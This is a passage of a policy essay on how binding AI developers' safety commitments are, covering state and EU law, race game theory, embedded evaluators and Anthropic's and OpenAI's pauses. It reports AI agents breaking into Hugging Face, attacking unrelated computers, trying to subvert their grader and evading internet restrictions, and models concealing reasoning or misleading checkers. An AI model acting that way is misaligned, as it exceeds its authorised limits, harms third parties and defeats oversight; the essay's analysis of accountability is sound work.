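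The deadlines are still defensible. Memories fade, and a company eventually needs to know that its old decisions will stand. Musk had also been unusually well placed to see what was happening, so we can't infer much from the verdict about how a court would treat an ordinary donor. An ordinary donor might not be allowed to sue, since enforcing charitable purposes is mainly the attorney general's job. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case.

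### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring, because it was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters and most of its charitable assets in California. They used this leverage to get commitments from OpenAI before the deal went through. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, recorded the terms in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, in a memorandum of understanding.

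The main terms give the OpenAI Foundation powers over the company's directors and releases, and require the directors to set aside shareholders' returns on questions of safety. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may attend the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance, so that they can object.

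The Foundation's committee monitors safety day to day, and the attorneys general monitor whether the Foundation keeps its side of the agreement. A breach doesn't seem to trigger an automatic, fixed fine. An attorney general would have to ask a court to order compliance or, in a serious case, the removal of the charity's directors or the return of its assets. These remedies are powerful, but using them against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars takes a determined official.

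The terms do fix the content of some promises. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework on its own, but it can't abolish the committee's power to stop a release without going back to the attorneys general. Both attorneys general are elected, though, and neither has a duty to insist on every term forever, so the protection depends on who holds the office, as it did with the Whigs in Stasavage's account of England. The agreement also lets the committee decide how much danger is too much. If the committee approves a risky model in good faith, OpenAI has probably kept its promise.

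### Laws on safety frameworks

Few developers are charities, so lawmakers have begun to write rules for safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legally required.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers required topics, such as how they assess catastrophic risk, secure their models' weights and respond to incidents. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million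 for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about having followed it. The law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes in such statements.

The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stays in the framework. But the company writes the framework and decides when to change it. Lawmakers chose the framework's topics and left companies to set the thresholds and safeguards and to decide whether to promise a pause. They also didn't define a material change, as Zhu points out, or require companies to list each one.

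A company can keep its legal obligations in a different document from its best-known promises. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the framework's wording on revisions follows the California statute almost exactly. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them. A company may have innocent reasons for keeping separate documents, such as wanting one text that satisfies lawyers and another that sets out its wider plans. But people should check which document contains a promise before assuming that the state will enforce it.

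In an early dispute, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require. OpenAI was treating the programming model as highly capable at cyberattacks. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project could not take this to court because only the attorney general can sue under the law. No public ruling on the accusation has been found.

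New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer could not have escaped that rule by editing its own policy. The final version drops this ban and mostly follows California's law, so it enforces whatever framework the developer currently has. It requires faster incident reporting than California does and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

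Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors with access to a company's records could find breaches that outsiders would never see. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework has to accept the latest version, however weak. The audits would constrain what a company promises only if auditors could also judge whether its framework was good enough.

### Europe's rule about the risk itself

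The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever they have promised, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public safety. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

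Companies can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, though this is not the only way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must keep a safety framework and, as Zhu notes, send each update to the Commission's AI Office. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing it. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question whether those criteria satisfy the Act.

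| Law | What a developer can't remove by editing its framework | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The duty to publish a framework on the required topics, follow it and justify material changes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
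| EU AI Act | The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Deleting a pause clause

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue. Its framework commits it to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. In February, its managers learn that the next model will probably be able to do this by April, well before the safeguards are finished.

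If the developer keeps the clause and trains the model anyway, it violates SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the developer takes in that much about every ten minutes.

It could instead delete the clause on 1 March. By 31 March it publishes the new framework and justifies the change on the grounds that rivals are continuing and that pausing alone would achieve little. When the model reaches the dangerous level in April, the developer has no clause left to break and has complied with the law. SB 53 requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality. The developer could still be liable for lying, for example if it claimed that the unfinished safeguards were working. The law also seems to let the developer follow the new policy for up to 30 days while the public can read only the old one.

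The outcome could be different in Europe. If the developer has signed the Code, it must send the new framework to the AI Office and still judge the model's risks acceptable before going ahead. If it rewrote its criteria so that the model passed, the Commission could argue that the company was no longer reducing systemic risk as the Act requires. The company would then have to defend its decision to release the model, not just its edits to the framework. A fine of 3 per cent would come to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Even this might not outweigh the value of a leading model, and the Commission would have to win an argument about an uncertain danger.

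Under SB 53, a developer still can't make the change silently without breaking the law, and outsiders get a date, a new text and a stated reason they can quote later. In the model of repeated dealings, the law raises the chance of detection much more than the penalty. Lawmakers had good reason to be cautious about going further. If a state made every voluntary promise permanent, companies would promise as little as possible, and they would be stuck with safety tests that had turned out not to work. A legislature that wanted to protect pause clauses in particular could require long notice before a company weakened one, like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules.

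### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly, although Trump described it as "morally binding". California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor, but it does make it illegal for a company to ignore its own published framework. The accord could gain some legal force indirectly if a company falsely told customers or investors that it was complying.

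American state laws on AI may not last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt (override) many of them. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

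Supporters of pre-emption argue that a patchwork of state rules burdens developers and that a national technology needs national rules. A federal law could in principle be stricter than California's. It could also set the content of some promises for every American developer, which would ease the fear of losing to a domestic rival. Opponents worry that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little in their place. American developers would then be free to ignore their own frameworks unless they had misled a customer or an investor, misused a charity's assets or broken a contract.

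## Inspection and promises that depend on rivals

If a law bound every developer, none would have to fear losing to a rival that had promised nothing. Without such a law, a developer can make a promise that depends on what its rivals do, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. How much such a promise restrains a developer depends on what it would gain by racing and what it can find out about its rivals.

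### When holding back pays

Suppose two equally capable firms are each deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model or race to finish it. Each must choose before it can see what the other has done. The table gives one firm's payoff in made-up units.

| The firm's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |

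If racing alone is worth 3, both firms do best when both hold back. But a firm that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back pays if

4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3.

A firm that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore race, because racing gives it an average payoff of 2.6 and holding back gives 2.4, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. Each firm races only because it fears the other will, so an inspector who could show each of them that the other had stopped would solve the problem.

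Now let racing alone be worth 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and holding back is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + 3p. That would require p to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so it would still race if an inspector confirmed that its rival was holding back. To change that, racing has to carry a penalty. If an inspector catches a racing firm with probability q and the fine is F, a firm sure of its rival's restraint will hold back once qF is at least 1. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be at least 2.

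The rival's reaction can sometimes act as the penalty. Suppose an inspector exposes a racing firm halfway through the period, and the other firm then starts racing too. The first firm gets 5 for half the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get if both held back. The other firm averages 1 instead of 0. Holding back is then the better choice again if p is at least 2/3. But this works only if half a period's head start isn't decisive, and in AI it might be, because a leading model can help its developer build the next one.

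More rivals also make restraint harder. Suppose a company will hold back only if all its rivals do, and each rival is independently 90 per cent likely to. The chance that they all will is 73 per cent with three rivals and just under 66 per cent with four, which is too low to justify holding back even when racing alone is worth only 3.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model of a two-player race, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model includes the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Increasing the winner's advantage does the most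 to reduce the range of cases in which an agreement makes sense, much like raising the value of racing alone from 3 to 5. According to the column, Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" sets this advantage at its maximum.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has published two different promises that depend on competitors. In its Charter of April 2018, it worried about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

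The second promise appeared in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge that it was lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

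The Charter obliges OpenAI to give something up if a careful rival succeeds, whereas the framework frees it from an obligation after a careless rival's release. OpenAI would find it much harder to establish that the Charter's condition has been met, because that depends on a competitor's unreleased research and good intentions. Two companies can easily each see themselves as the safety-conscious project and the other as the threat. The Charter's promise has also become much harder to keep, because OpenAI was a non-profit with no popular product in 2018 and now has investors who expect it to compete.

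The framework's condition is easier to check, since people can often test a released model's safeguards themselves. It is also easier to meet, because one careless company is enough. Suppose three developers each have such a clause and keep their safeguards at 10 on an invented scale. A fourth developer, which has promised nothing, releases a similar model with safeguards at 4. Each of the three can drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then drops to 2, the others can go to 3. Protection has then fallen at all four companies without anyone breaking a promise. Safeguards could even weaken before the careless release, because a company that expects its rivals to use their clauses has less reason to pay for safeguards it may soon drop.

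OpenAI's other conditions should slow this down. Three more weakly protected models could add a lot of risk, and OpenAI has to announce each reduction, which gives critics a chance to object. But OpenAI itself decides how much risk each reduction adds.

A promise that applies only if every rival joins has the opposite weakness, because a single refusal cancels the duty to hold back. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the programmer who writes the blog Tech Trenches recalls describing an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if all its rivals did as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

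### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them, according to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI then stopped some of its own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the final training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported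 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI had promised something like this beforehand. Under its 2025 framework, it would halt development of a model at the highest danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in hacking. But it hadn't promised to pause for a set length of time, or said how outsiders would know when it was safe to resume.

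The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it still had a new flagship product to sell. Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't been released, but only people inside the company could see whether a training run had stopped.

These pauses are also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back for the public's sake while rivals raced. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

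### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading developer, that developers in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying the evaluators would check whether a company was "actually following" the practices it claimed to follow.

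Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called this a serious measure but objected that being watched isn't the same as slowing down, which still depended on others. For example, the companies would need an exemption from American competition law to coordinate. Still, starting with inspection makes sense if developers race mainly out of fear, because each needs some assurance about the others before it can safely hold back.

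OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

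By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both named evaluators, on very different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describe Anthropic's arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe OpenAI's.

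| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six researchers | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to an employee's; METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays; the two already run a joint business group |
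| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to; Apollo will publish two reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
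| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the engagements are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei had proposed such checks as the evaluators' main job. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

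OpenAI says that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, that the industry has no standard terms yet, and that this is a first phase. No law required it to give outsiders access, and the evaluators it chose are well respected. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, thinks the company shouldn't get to approve who carries out an independent investigation.

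Anthropic's terms with METR come much closer to what it promised. The six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The arrangement with Accenture is more doubtful because Accenture also does other significant business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing such business with it.

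Even with the best terms, such a small team may not be enough. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the access but said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in big banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of inspectors, who follow procedures established over decades. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem. They spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident.

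Evaluators also can't make a company act on the problems they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that someone has to make fixing them mandatory. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators. Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models before release. Rivals would have a motive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them.

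Letting evaluators in took some staff time at Anthropic and OpenAI and risked leaks or embarrassing findings, but it didn't require either company to give up revenue or delay a model. The promise was therefore fairly easy to keep, but two months later OpenAI had kept only part of it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Separately from the embedded evaluations, METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

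Anthropic's own index of test scores gave a similar result. Since October 2025 it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Staff claimed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do.

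The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research.

METR also read public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. No outsider could have found this by comparing published documents. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in and letting it publish the criticism.

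But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but unfortunately they would apply to almost any inspection of AI research, because a full account of how fast a company is moving may also show its rivals how to catch up. Without the redacted evidence, the public has to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal.

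The finding matters for Anthropic's two duties to delay, which can apply once automated research has doubled the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, describing a study by her colleagues at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

Even if she is right, Anthropic may not have to delay, because both duties also depend on where its competitors stand. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it can't show where the others stand. Anyone who wants to enforce a promise that depends on rivals has to inspect the rivals too.

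A treaty limiting the speed of research would face the same problem. In September Amodei compared a possible "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objected that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The newspaper noted that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. METR has since shown that inspectors can estimate the speed from inside, but this took them 11 weeks with the company's cooperation. Their estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which is wide enough that countries could easily dispute whether the limit had been broken.

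### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to a CNN report on Scripps News, the company is using the time to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to build computing systems that better protect its models' weights. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

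He also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

None of Anthropic's published rules required it to delay this training run. Tech Trenches points out that the company had mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, telling investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic therefore didn't invent the delay after the share sale to improve its image. The 14-day wait was new, and Anthropic calls it an experiment.

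Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. It probably hasn't given up that much progress, though, because work on its existing models continues.

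The effect of the waiting period depends on how often developers finish new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every four to six weeks. At that pace, the two-week wait Anthropic has imposed on itself would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for a third to a half of the time before the next one was finished. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the gap between those models and would restrict developers far more.

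The sceptics first question whether outsiders can verify Anthropic's claims. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which projects count as safety research during the 14 days. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. METR's researchers could in principle check both the delay and the waiting period, but Amodei didn't say that anyone would.

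The critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing models. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share sale. The delay affected a model that customers had never seen. Warnings and new products kept appearing close together, although Tech Trenches admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

Anthropic can answer that Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models. He thinks a complete halt is "infeasible and undesirable", and his main worry is that AI will soon be able to build its successors. Delaying the next model addresses that worry more directly than withdrawing a product already on sale. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its earlier Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*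 (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The delay, which Anthropic had no duty to make, is good evidence that it will give up some time without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is weaker evidence that the company would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself after seeing where it stood against its rivals. A company that wanted to be careful but couldn't be sure of its rivals might hold back in just this way, for as long as it could without losing its place.

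### Asking for a law

If competition really is what stops Anthropic from promising more, the company should support a rule that also binds its rivals, as Amodei does. He wants mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and he wants the government to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Such penalties would change a developer's choice even if racing alone were worth 5. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

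There is some evidence on the other side. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent danger of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days after Politico reported on it, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's November position may reflect a real change of mind, and the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support next should make this clearer.

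Other critics distrust the law itself. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies will end up writing rules that keep smaller ones out. Mowshowitz supports regulation but worries that it will be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could define a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it.

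In its own statement on 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. But it gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so nobody could say what would count as breaking the promise.

### Employees as monitors

Employees can see a training run stop or start without negotiating for access, and many understand what they see better than an evaluator would. They also gave several of the year's warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei agreed with much of this assessment in his essay a few days later, without naming Coxon.

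In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some of their models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK, the sources said some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some staff wanted new training to stop, and some feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

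So many sources at two competing companies are hard to dismiss, but readers can't check what anonymous people say they saw or tell how many of their colleagues disagree. Employees also have something to lose, since many own stock and all need their employer's permission to discuss confidential work. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or inside the company, but not if they go to the press.

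Evaluators could give employees a safer way to speak, provided the company allows it. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything staff tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outsiders. The justification is disputed, but an employee who knew about the firings would have good reason to hesitate to tell an evaluator that a pause had ended early. All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"
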